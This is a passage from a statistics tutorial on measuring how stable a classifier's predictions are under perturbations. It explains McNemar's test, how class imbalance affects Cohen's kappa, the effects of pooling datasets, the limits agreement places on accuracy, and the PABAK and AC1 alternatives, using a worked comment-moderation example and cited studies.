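McNemar's test checks whether flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain. It uses only the items that flipped. If the perturbation favours neither direction, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Like κ, the test can be applied to paired predictions without gold labels.

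In the typo test, 35 comments lost their flag and 25 gained one. A split at least this uneven would happen about 25% of the time by chance, so the test gives no clear evidence that typos make the model more lenient. If there had been 40 flips and all of them had removed a flag, the p-value would be about two in a trillion.

With more than two labels, the tester has to decide which flips to compare. When the sentiment classifier labelled 200 paraphrased reviews, 12 moved from neutral to positive and 4 moved the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.08. Comparing all moves towards a more favourable label with all moves towards a less favourable one gives counts of 22 and 14 and a p-value of 0.24. The evidence that paraphrasing made the reviews read as more favourable is therefore weak.

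Researchers often apply the test to correctness instead, which does require gold labels. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about breast scans, then shuffled the answer options and added some fillers. When MedGemma-4B assessed the scans for signs of cancer, 1,685 correct answers became wrong and 431 wrong answers became correct, a significant difference. When InternVL3-8B judged breast density, the counts were 813 and 763, and the difference was not significant.

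But InternVL3-8B was unstable. More than a quarter of its density answers had changed between right and wrong, and these changes nearly cancelled out. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small changes to text, reports a milder case. A perturbation involving easily confused words had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, yet it changed around fifty answers per model. McNemar's test can't detect this kind of instability, so it should accompany κ and not replace it.

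The p-value also depends on the number of flips, so a very small shift can be significant in a large test, and it helps to report the size of the shift too. For two labels, Shankar and Bangdiwala describe a bias index, which is the difference between the two flip counts divided by the number of items. Its absolute value is 0.01 for the typos and 0.04 for the perturbation that only removes flags.

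## How class imbalance changes kappa

When the staff deleted the full stops, 4% of the comments changed label and κ was 0.78. If the model had flagged half of the comments instead of a tenth, the same 4% would have given a κ of 0.92. If it had flagged only 2%, κ would have been slightly below zero.

For two labels, a short formula gives all three values. Suppose the model flags the same share p of the comments in both runs. Chance agreement is then p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the flip rate expected by chance is 2p(1 − p). Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual flip rate, d, to this expected rate:

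κ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

The divisor is 0.5 when the model flags half of the comments, and it shrinks towards zero as either label becomes rare. The table shows what happens with 1,000 comments when 20 lose their flag and 20 others gain one:

| Share flagged in both runs | Raw agreement | Flips expected by chance | Original flags that survive | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 500 | 480 of 500 | 0.92 |
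| 10% | 96% | 180 | 80 of 100 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 96% | 95 | 30 of 50 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 96% | 39 | 0 of 20 | −0.02 |

Raw agreement is the same in every row, but losing 20 flags removes 4% of them when the model flagged 500 comments and all of them when it flagged 20. If s is the share of flags that survive the perturbation, the formula becomes κ = (s − p) / (1 − p). When the model flags very few comments, p is small and κ is close to s.

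Kappa also becomes more sensitive to each flip as the classes become less balanced. Each additional percentage point of flipped labels lowers κ by 0.02 when the model flags half of the comments, and by 0.26 when it flags 2%. κ stays at 0.8 or above if the model changes up to 10% of its labels in the first case, but only up to about 0.8% in the second.

With more than two labels, the divisor is 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. Extra labels increase it only slightly if they are rare. The divisor is 0.18 for two labels with shares of 90% and 10%, and 0.185 for three labels with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%.

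### High agreement with low kappa

Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago, because most diseases affect only a minority of patients. Its usual name comes from Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. In the first, as Shankar and Bangdiwala summarize it, κ can be low despite high raw agreement if both raters use one label much more than the other.

Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate this with invented tables of 100 items. Two raters who agree on 85 items get a κ of 0.70 if they use both labels about equally often, but 0.32 if each answers "yes" 85 to 90 times. In another table, the raters agree on 90 items, all of them "yes", and κ is −0.05.

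In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs for an abnormality that, if severe, rules a dog out of breeding. Based on the left eyes, both approved 52 dogs for breeding and both rejected one, and they disagreed about seven. They agreed on 88% of the dogs, but κ was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the table, moving 25 dogs from approved by both to rejected by both. Raw agreement was still 88%, but κ rose to 0.77.

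They present this as a change in balance with agreement held constant, but the edited examiners agree much more often on which dogs to reject. In the real data, eight dogs got a "no" from at least one examiner, and one of those got a "no" from both. In the edited data, 33 dogs got a "no" from at least one examiner, and 26 of those got a "no" from both. A breeder who wanted to know whether a second examiner would confirm a rejection would be right to trust the edited pair more.

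Kappa can be high despite imbalance, as it was for the right eyes. The examiners said "yes" for about nine in ten of these too, but they disagreed on only one of 58, and κ was 0.91. Kowalska and colleagues attribute the gap in κ between the left and right eyes mainly to the examiners disagreeing more often on the left eyes. With the left eyes' disagreement rate and the right eyes' chance agreement, κ would be 0.41, so imbalance explains less than a third of the gap.

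In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. When the evaluators judged whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities, they agreed on 84% of the trials, but κ was 0.04. When they rated the trials' quality as good or poor, they agreed on 87%, and κ was 0.74. Zec and colleagues conclude that the low values of κ are misleading and that researchers might always do better to use AC1, a coefficient that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates.

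Zec and colleagues' own data give reasons to take the low κ values seriously. One evaluator never chose "community", while the other two chose it four and six times, so the three never all chose it for the same trial. The evaluators also classified the trials' designs, and κ was 0.23 while AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, so the disagreement was real, and κ reflects it better than AC1 does.

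They also say that the problem tends to appear once one label's share passes 60%, but that threshold seems too low. With a flip rate of 4%, κ falls only from 0.92 at a 50% share to 0.917 at 60% and 0.89 at 75%. In simulations by Kowalska and colleagues, where raters always agree on 88% of items, κ also changes little between shares of 25% and 75%.

### When raw and chance agreement are both close to 1

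Small differences in agreement can produce large differences in κ when one label dominates. Essential AI encountered this while labelling web pages for *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a collection of text for training language models. It trained a small model to imitate the labels of a larger one, then compared each model's labels with those of two reference models. These comparisons were between different models, not two runs of one model. Essential AI also used a variant of κ that allows up to two labels per page, but the final step of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's κ.

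For one category, errors left over from extracting a page's text, raw agreement was 0.93 for the larger model and 0.79 for the smaller one. Chance agreement was 0.75 and 0.71. κ differed much more between the models, at 0.74 for the larger and 0.27 for the smaller.

For another category, the education level a page requires, the two measures disagreed about which model was better:

| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
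|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger model** | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| **Smaller model** | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The smaller model disagreed with the references half as often, on 2% of the pages instead of 4%. But the disagreement expected by chance fell by more than half, from 28% to 9%. Both models had the same pages and references, so the difference in chance agreement must come from the smaller model's labels. It may have used the most common labels more, or given a page two labels more often, which makes a match easier. In either case, its higher raw agreement is weak evidence that it had learned to judge education level better.

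κ and raw agreement can rank two models differently only if the models' chance agreement differs. If two moderation models have the same label shares as each other in both runs, the one with fewer flips always has the higher κ.

Rounding also matters here. If a report rounds raw agreement to 0.98 and chance agreement to 0.91, κ could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.84. Testers who want others to be able to check their κ should publish the counts.

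Essential AI goes further in its discussion, claiming that κ can take any value from −1 to 1 however close raw and chance agreement are to 1. This is true if the two can vary freely, but they can't when each comment gets one label per run. If a model flags 2% of comments in each run, the two runs can disagree on at most 4% of comments, so κ can't fall below about −0.02. With two labels whose shares are the same in both runs, the lowest possible κ is −p / (1 − p), where p is the share of the rarer label. When one label is rare, the large swings in κ therefore happen between about 0 and 1.

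*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted κ of −0.11, near this lower limit, for ratings of the form of legal summaries, even though 78.6% of the scores matched exactly and the rest were one point apart. The paper calls this a textbook case of the kappa paradox. If both sets of ratings used only the same two neighbouring scores, in the same proportions, and no summary received the rarer score in both sets, κ would be −0.12. The reported value therefore suggests that almost no summary received the rarer score in both sets.

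### Whether to drop kappa

Some researchers avoid κ because they regard its dependence on label shares as a defect. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give the same answer to reworded versions of a prompt. Earlier work on this problem had used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two sets of labels. Hejabi and colleagues used raw agreement instead, citing Hoehler's (2000) discussion of the paradox.

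Hejabi and colleagues also reported F1 to detect collapsed models, which give every item the same label. F1 combines the share of positive items a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, so it requires gold labels. They had these labels only because they evaluated on validation data, since most of the official test sets for their tasks are unlabelled. Someone using an unlabelled test set can still measure raw agreement but can't use F1 to detect collapsed models.

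Their results show why the safeguard was necessary. Before their training, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had a raw agreement of 85% both when judging whether one sentence follows from another and when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its F1 was 78% on the first task but only 11% on the second, which suggests that it hardly ever gave the positive answer on the second. If only 8% of its answers were positive, chance alone would produce a raw agreement of 85%. Counting the predicted labels would have revealed this imbalance without gold labels.

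*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also omits κ, because the items its annotators labelled were deliberately uneven. In one set of 50, the annotators agreed on 49. If all 49 had the same label, κ would be 0. If one of the 49 had the other label, κ would be 0.66, and if the labels were evenly split, it would be about 0.96. The best reason to distrust κ under severe imbalance is that a single item can move it from chance level to a respectable score, so it needs a large sample. But a reader who sees only 98% agreement can't tell which case occurred, so omitting κ is a poor solution unless the paper prints the table of counts.

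Other researchers choose κ because of class imbalance, the same reason that these papers reject it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared language models' safety judgments with people's. The researchers used κ instead of F1 because they expected mostly negative judgments and considered κ robust to imbalance. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) added κ because common negative cases can inflate raw agreement.

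In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models annotated the same set of answers. In one category, all three marked nearly every answer "false", so their raw agreement was high, but their κ was low because they disagreed about which few answers should be "true".

These researchers use "robust" in different senses. Kappa is robust to imbalance in that a model can't raise it just by using one label most of the time. Anyone who uses it for that reason has to accept that it isn't robust in another sense, because its value for a given flip rate changes with the label shares.

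The bottom row of the first table gives the clearest argument for using κ with the moderation model. The model flagged 20 comments before the perturbation and 20 different ones afterwards, so deleting the full stops changed every decision to remove a comment. Raw agreement was still 96%, while κ was −0.02. The result is bad, so the low κ is not paradoxical.

Holzmann and Klar (2024) show in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* that as the positive class becomes rarer, the classifier with the highest κ against gold labels detects a smaller share of the positive cases. In their simulation of a related score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, the highest-scoring classifier found 77% of the positives when they made up 30% of the data, but only about 32% when they made up 1%.

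κ has a similar limitation when it is used on paired predictions. Suppose the model originally flags 20 of 1,000 comments. κ is 0.66 whether a perturbation removes 10 of those flags and adds none, or removes none and adds 20. Staff who worry about missing threats would consider the first result worse, so they should look at lost and gained flags separately.

### When each measure stays constant

Critics of κ usually compare cases with the same flip rate, as in the first table. This comparison fixes raw agreement in advance, which makes it look stable and κ look erratic. Under the copy model, where each prediction is either carried over or redrawn at random, κ stays constant and the flip rate changes with the label shares.

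For raw agreement to be the constant one, the perturbation would have to flip every prediction with the same probability, whatever its label. A faulty connection that reversed 4% of the labels at random would do this. The table compares the two cases:

| Share flagged originally | Copy model: flip rate | Copy model: κ | Random reversals: flip rate | Random reversals: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.78 | 4% | 0.92 |
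| 10% | 4.0% | 0.78 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.78 | 4% | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.9% | 0.78 | 4% | 0.47 |

When labels are reversed at random, κ falls less than in the first table because the share of each label also changes. If the model originally flags 2% of the comments, the reversals add many more flags than they remove, and the flagged share rises to 5.8%.

Neither case is realistic for typos, which mostly flip the model's decisions on borderline comments. The effect of class imbalance therefore depends on where those comments are. Suppose the staff add 9,000 birthday greetings to the original 1,000 comments, and the model keeps every greeting in both runs. The flip rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, so raw agreement rises to 99.6%, although the model is no more robust than before. Kappa rises only from 0.78 to 0.80.

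If the staff instead add 800 blatant threats, and the model flags all of them in both runs, κ rises from 0.78 to 0.96. So easy examples of the common label raise κ only a little, while easy examples of the rare label raise it a lot. Testers who choose their own test items can raise either measure without changing the model.

The staff can check which measure is more stable on their own site without gold labels. For instance, they can split the comments by forum and calculate both measures for forums where the model flags many comments and forums where it flags few. The measure that is steadier across forums is more useful for predicting how the model will behave on a new one.

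### Single-label bias

Weber and colleagues worried that a bias towards a single label might inflate κ in their test, which asked models whether a text makes a claim true, false or inconclusive. They measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is zero when a model always gives the same label and highest when it uses all labels equally often. The smaller models were more biased. This bias didn't account for the main results, but they say they may have overestimated κ for the smaller models without instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions).

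This worry applies to raw agreement but generally not to κ. If a model picks each of the three labels at random a third of the time, its raw agreement is 33%. If it still picks at random but chooses "true" 94% of the time, its raw agreement rises to 89%. Chance agreement rises by the same amount, so expected κ stays at about 0.

When a model responds to the text, bias can even lower κ, because each flip lowers κ more when the label shares are uneven. The error in Weber and colleagues' scores could therefore be in the opposite direction from the one they feared. Instruction-tuned models had higher κ than the others and used the labels more evenly, so some of their advantage might come from the label shares and not from fewer flips. Publishing raw agreement and label shares next to each κ would show how much.

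Single-label bias can still produce a high κ in two cases. The first is when a model gives every item the same label, which leaves κ undefined, and the evaluator sets it to 1. The second is when the evaluator combines predictions from sources where the model favours different labels.

### Pooling datasets

Suppose a tester has two datasets of 1,000 items each. The model labels 90% of the first positive and 10% of the second, both before and after a perturbation. Within each dataset, the perturbed predictions are unrelated to the original ones. The tester then puts all 2,000 pairs of predictions into one table:

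| | Share positive | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First dataset** | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| **Second dataset** | 10% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| **Both together** | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |

Pooling the two datasets leaves raw agreement at 82% but lowers chance agreement to 50%, because the positive labels in one dataset balance the negative labels in the other. Kappa therefore rises from 0 to 0.64, although no prediction has changed.

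The pooled κ does reflect a reliable difference in how the model treats the two datasets. If one came from a spam folder and the other from a gardening forum, the model might be recognising the source and then labelling at random within each. A site that ran the model only on its gardening forum would then get none of the stability that a κ of 0.64 suggests.

Pooling datasets raises κ more when their shares of positive labels are further apart. If two equally large datasets each have κ = 0 and their positive shares average 50%, the pooled κ is the square of the difference between the shares. It is 0.64 for shares of 90% and 10%, but 0.16 for 70% and 30%. Pooling can also make a fairly stable model look more stable. If the shares are 90% and 10% and 4% of the labels flip in each dataset, with equal numbers each way, κ is 0.78 in each dataset but 0.92 when they are pooled.

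The same can happen with prompts. In some of Weber and colleagues' prompts, all the solved examples have the same randomly chosen label, which could push a model towards that label. Suppose one such prompt makes a model answer "true" 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A tester who changed the number of examples in both and pooled the results could get a κ of 0.64, even if each prompt's bias was the only thing that stayed the same.

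The tester can avoid the problem by calculating κ separately for each dataset and then averaging the values. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe an alternative, also called pooled kappa. It averages raw agreement and chance agreement separately, then puts the two averages into the usual formula. They discuss it for combining several categories of label, but it works for datasets too. In the example above, both averages are 82%, so κ is correctly 0.

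This method also works when κ is undefined for one of the datasets. Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation by De Vries and colleagues in which the method's estimate was almost always closer to the true value than the average of the separate kappas.

The drawback of averaging raw and chance agreement across datasets before computing kappa is that datasets with balanced labels have more influence. Suppose the model flags 50% of the comments on one forum and 2% on another, and 4% of the labels on each forum flip, half in each direction. The kappas are 0.92 and −0.02, and their average is 0.45. Averaging raw and chance agreement first gives 0.85, which would hide that the model no longer flags any of the comments it originally flagged on the second forum.

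## What agreement can and cannot say about accuracy

If deleting the final full stop never changes whether a comment should be removed, the staff can calculate the largest possible change in accuracy without labelling any comments. A comment with the same prediction in both runs is either right both times or wrong both times, so only the 40 comments whose predictions flipped can change the accuracy. If all 40 went from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by 4 percentage points, and if all 40 went from wrong to right, it would rise by 4.

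The flip rate is therefore the largest possible change in accuracy. It can be written in terms of κ by rearranging the formula:

flip rate = (1 − κ) × (1 − P_e)

For the comments, the flip rate is 0.22 × 0.18 = 0.04, so accuracy could change by at most 4 points. κ alone doesn't determine this limit, because a model with the same κ that flagged half of the comments would have a flip rate of 11%, and its accuracy could change by up to 11 points. Raw agreement gives the limit directly, so it is the better measure for this purpose.

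The flips also prove that the model makes some errors. Each flipped comment has two different predictions and only one correct answer, so at least one prediction is wrong. The two runs therefore contain at least 40 errors in total, an average of at least 20 per run, or 2%. In general, the average error rate of the two runs is at least half the flip rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) state the equivalent result in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two classifiers, each with an error rate of ε, can disagree on at most 2ε of the items.

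More runs can raise this minimum. In the earlier example where five sets of paraphrases each flipped a different 40 comments, comparing the original run with any one of the others still gives a minimum of 2%. But across all six runs, 200 comments received one label five times and the other label once. At least one of the six labels on each of these comments must be wrong, so there are at least 200 errors in 6,000 predictions, or 3.3%.

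If the staff can label a few comments, they should start with the 40 whose predictions flipped. Those labels are enough to calculate exactly how much accuracy changed. If 25 predictions went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy fell by one percentage point, whatever the correct labels of the other 960 comments are. Labels for those 960 matter only for measuring how accurate the model is overall.

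### The same agreement at 95% and 60% accuracy

Agreement sets no useful upper limit on the error. Here are two models that both produce the table from the full-stop test, with 80 comments flagged twice, 880 kept twice and 20 flips in each direction:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in both runs** | 930 | 580 |
| **Wrong in both runs** | 30 | 380 |
| **Right, then wrong** | 20 | 20 |
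| **Wrong, then right** | 20 | 20 |
| **Accuracy in each run** | 95% | 60% |

κ is 0.78 for both. They could even be the same model, making the same predictions for two sites with different rules. If the first site removes only threats and the second also removes insults, a model that lets insults through could be 95% accurate on one and 60% accurate on the other. With two labels, one prediction in each flipped pair must be right, so this table is compatible with any average error from 2% to 98%.

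Repeated errors like model B's are common. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured how consistently models from two families answered financial questions when the questions were varied in ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those, 77.7% were the same wrong answer in every variant. Nearly half of all the errors would therefore have produced no flips.

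Stable answers can still be mostly right. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 850 of its correct answers and 60 of its wrong ones are stable. About 7% of its stable answers are wrong, compared with 44% of its unstable ones. Instability is a good reason to check an answer, but someone who checked only unstable answers would miss 60 of the 100 errors.

### Flips that don't lower accuracy

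With three or more labels, a prediction can flip from one wrong label to another. If the sentiment classifier calls a positive review negative and then, after paraphrasing, neutral, it is wrong both times and its accuracy doesn't change. Paraphrasing flipped the predictions for 36 of the 200 reviews, so the average error rate across the two runs must be at least 9%. If all 36 flips were between wrong labels, the average error rate would be at least 18%, and accuracy would be the same in both runs.

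Other flips correct an error. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) found many of these with *FLUKE*, a set of small linguistic changes for testing language models. One test replaced names and cultural references in English sentences with ones from regions such as Oceania and Central Asia. When models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in these sentences, they improved after the change more often than they got worse.

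FLUKE counts an item as unrobust whenever the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that a model that gets an item right only after a change in wording is relying on the wording rather than the content. This is a fair reason to count such flips as instability, and κ counts them too. But neither κ nor FLUKE's score distinguishes typos that make 40 correct predictions wrong from typos that make 20 wrong and correct 20 others, a difference that would matter to a site deciding whether to worry about typos.

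The two measures treat flips between wrong labels differently. These lower raw agreement, but FLUKE ignores them because the item was wrong both times.

### When the perturbation changes the right answer

So far, swapping letters has not changed the correct label for any comment. Suppose instead that it does for 10 of the 1,000 comments, turning five insults into harmless words and five harmless words into insults. A perfect moderator that flags 100 comments in each run will change its decision on all 10, and its κ will be 0.94. A model that is equally accurate on the original comments but makes the same decisions after the swaps will have a κ of 1, even though it gets 10 of the altered comments wrong.

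The limits on accuracy also loosen if the perturbation changes the right answer for a share g of the items. Accuracy can then change by as much as the flip rate plus g, and the average error is at least half the difference between the flip rate and g. With a flip rate of 4% and g at 1%, accuracy could change by up to 5 points, and the minimum average error falls from 2% to 1.5%. Once g reaches 4%, the flips no longer prove that the model made any errors.

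For some perturbations, g is very large. Otmakhova and colleagues asked people to label modified film reviews without seeing the original labels, and found that adding a negation had changed the right answer for 53% of them. The figure wasn't higher because some negations, such as "not unafraid", roughly preserve the meaning. When the task was to identify whom a pronoun referred to, swapping two people's grammatical roles changed the answer 82% of the time. If positive and negative reviews were equally common before and after the negations, a perfect model would have a κ of about −0.06, while a model that ignored every negation would have a κ of 1.

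FLUKE avoids this problem by scoring each prediction against an updated label. A model passes if its predictions are correct both before and after the change, whether or not the correct label changed. On school mathematics problems, negation changed the correctness of 12.8% of answers on average, compared with 2.9% across all 13 tests. Otmakhova and colleagues found that the models often failed to account for the altered premise, which suggests that the models had memorised the problems. Comparing only the old and new answers would have made these failures look like robustness.

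Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) test the two kinds of change separately. Their *Judge Reliability Harness* evaluates language models that grade other models' responses. One test rewrites a response so that the correct grade is reversed, and the judge should change its verdict. Others change only the layout, wording or length, and the verdict should stay the same. On a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, four judges gave the expected verdict 50% of the time when the correct grade was reversed, but 72.5% to 82.5% of the time after layout changes.

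The tests used only about ten source items per benchmark, and on another benchmark the judges did slightly better on reversed grades than on layout changes, so the results are too limited to show which kind of test is harder. They do show why a tester might want both, since a judge that misses half of the reversals could still have a high κ under layout changes.

### Checking that the answer stays the same

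Testers don't need gold labels to check that a perturbation preserves the answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked this for *Brittlebench*, which perturbs the questions in existing benchmarks. They count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is lost. They concentrated on the four perturbations most likely to fail: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each perturbation on each of six benchmarks and found 5 failures in 2,400. The failures involved words or symbols that carried the logic of a question. For example, deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

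A failure rate of 0.2% would hardly affect the limits on accuracy. But three human experts also judged a smaller sample, and they agreed with GPT-5 only 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 found almost no failures, most of the disagreements were presumably cases where an expert thought the meaning had changed. The true failure rate could therefore be several per cent, enough to cancel the minimum error implied by a flip rate of 4%.

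The result may not carry over to other tasks either. A typo in a multiple-choice science question rarely changes which option is correct, whereas a moderation decision can depend on one offensive word. Staff should check a sample of the site's own comments, along with every flip.

### Whether stable predictions tend to be correct

Agreement can't guarantee accuracy, but the two could still be correlated in practice. In an early study from 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of neural networks on separate datasets and found that each pair disagreed on new items about as often as each network made errors. Jiang and colleagues found almost the same when both networks had the same training data and differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. On standard image benchmarks, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

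They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that the share of networks predicting a label matches how often that label is right. Suppose 80% of the networks label each image in some group a cat and 20% label it a dog. If the networks are calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. A randomly chosen network is wrong when it labels a dog "cat" or a cat "dog", which happens 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Two randomly chosen networks disagree when one predicts "cat" and the other predicts "dog", which the same calculation shows also happens 32% of the time.

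Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this argument is circular in practice. To know whether the networks are calibrated on new data, a tester needs labels for that data, and with those labels the tester could measure the error rate directly. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful.

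The equality can't hold in general for one model's predictions before and after a perturbation. The moderation model has a fixed error rate on the original comments, but its flip rate depends on how severe the perturbation is. Deleting full stops flips 4% of the labels and swapping letters flips 6%, so at least one of these flip rates must differ from the error rate.

A weaker relationship is more plausible, in which models that are more stable under the same perturbation might tend to be more accurate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested this on 150 image classifiers in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. They rotated each image or removed its colour, and scored the pair of predictions as zero if the labels differed. If the labels matched, the score was the geometric mean of the model's confidence in the two predictions. The correlation between a model's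 average score and its accuracy was above 0.91 for rotation and above 0.84 for removing colour.

κ may be a poorer guide because it uses only the predicted labels. When Deng and colleagues ignored confidence and just counted matches, the correlation with accuracy was weaker on images that differed from the training data. A high correlation also doesn't turn a stability score into an accuracy. For that, a tester needs some models or datasets with known accuracy to show which scores go with which accuracies.

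The relationship can also fail when models are built to be stable. Deng and colleagues warn that it may not hold for networks designed to be unaffected by rotation. They found a hint of this in models trained on heavily altered copies of images. These models followed the general trend on two test sets but not on a third, which contained images chosen to be difficult.

There is some similar evidence for language models. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) classified language models' annotations as consistent or inconsistent by comparing them with a smaller "student" model's labels or with the language model's other outputs. The consistent annotations were more accurate. The ratio of consistent to inconsistent annotations also correlated with accuracy, at 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o Mini, both now old. The reported p-values imply only about ten data points for each correlation,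 so the exact values are uncertain.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If consistent answers are more often right, training a model to be more consistent might also make it more accurate. Hejabi and colleagues tried this with Flip-Flop Consistency, which trains without gold labels. For each item, the method takes the answer the model gives under most wordings of the prompt, then trains the model to give that answer under all of them.

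Across 11 datasets, raw agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.62 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and mean F1, which measures performance against gold labels, rose by 8.94 points. On a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, F1 rose from 35% to 70%.

Agreement rose on all 11 datasets, but F1 fell slightly on two. On one of them, the word-meaning task on which F1 had started at only 11%, agreement rose by 2 points and F1 fell by about 1.5. Before training, most wordings agreed on an answer for 99.6% of the validation items, but the F1 of these majority answers was only 1.2%, so the method was training the model to repeat its mistakes.

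Hejabi and colleagues also used gold labels to select the version of each trained model with the highest F1 on validation data. Someone with no labels couldn't do this and might see smaller gains.

Swarm distillation, an earlier method, trains the model to move its output for each wording towards the average over all wordings, including those that lead to bad answers. Hejabi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and others, which found that it improved consistency but lowered overall performance. When Hejabi and colleagues tested it themselves, agreement fell by 0.38 points on average and F1 rose by 1.40. On one dataset, about what pronouns refer to, agreement fell by almost 6 points while F1 rose by almost 4.

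Training can improve both agreement and F1 yet make agreement a worse guide to how many errors remain. Hejabi and colleagues also applied Flip-Flop Consistency to a small Llama model. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers per question, its raw agreement rose from 81% to 98.9% and its F1 from 52% to 67%. The resulting flip rate of 1.1% means that the average error must be at least about half a per cent, but an F1 of 67% implies a much higher error.

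## Other measures of the same predictions

The staff can compute many scores besides κ from the same counts. The table below compares some of them on two results from earlier sections, each with 1,000 comments and 40 flips. In the first, the model flags 100 comments in each run, including 80 that it flags in both. In the second, it flags 20 comments in each run, with no overlap.

| Measure | What it corrects for | 80 of 100 flags survive | 0 of 20 flags survive |
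|---|---|---|---|
| **Flip rate** | Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Cohen's κ** | Each run's label shares | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| **Scott's π** | Label shares averaged over both runs | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| **Matthews correlation** | Each run's label shares | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| **Adjusted kappa** | The number of labels | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | An estimate of how often the model guesses | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| **Agreement on flagged comments** | Nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
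| **Agreement on unflagged comments** | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 |

None of these measures requires gold labels. Their values differ widely for the second result, in which the model reversed every decision to remove a comment.

### Adjusted kappa and AC1

Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement to 1/2 for two labels, however often the model uses each. The usual kappa formula then simplifies to 2P_o − 1, which is 0.92 for both results.

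PABAK depends only on raw agreement, so it ranks two-label models in the same order as raw agreement does. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting it next to κ, and treat a large gap between the two as a warning. For the dogs' left eyes, PABAK was 0.77 and κ was 0.18. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, which rated street features from panoramic photographs, also recommends reporting both, because PABAK ignores differences in how common each feature is. But a gap mostly shows that the label shares are uneven, which a tester can see from the shares themselves.

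PABAK has one useful interpretation, as the share of comments that aren't borderline. In the earlier case where the model decides 80 borderline comments by coin toss, about 40 flip between runs, so PABAK is about 0.92. This interpretation works only if the coin is fair, and two runs aren't enough to check that.

The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on a similar idea. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains that he imagined raters who are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for the rest. He defined chance agreement as the probability that at least one rater tosses a coin and the two agree, which is half the share of items involving a toss.

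Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it from the label shares as 4p(1 − p), where p is one label's share averaged over both runs. The estimate is 1 when the two labels are equally common and close to 0 when one is rare. For the full-stop test, the estimate is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Chance agreement is half of that, or 0.18, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.95.

When the label shares are the same in both runs, 0.18 is also the flip rate expected by chance. Vach and Gerke's main objection is that κ subtracts an expected agreement rate while AC1 subtracts an expected disagreement rate. The difference is easy to see when both formulas are written in terms of flips:

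κ = 1 − 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.78

AC1 = 1 − 0.04 / 0.82 = 0.95

κ divides the 40 flips by the 180 flips expected by chance, and AC1 divides them by the 820 matches expected by chance. If the flip rate stays at 4% while flags become rarer, κ therefore falls and AC1 rises.

### Whether AC1 should replace kappa

Researchers who choose AC1 usually do so because κ falls when one label dominates. They often cite *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote. The paper compares the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients.

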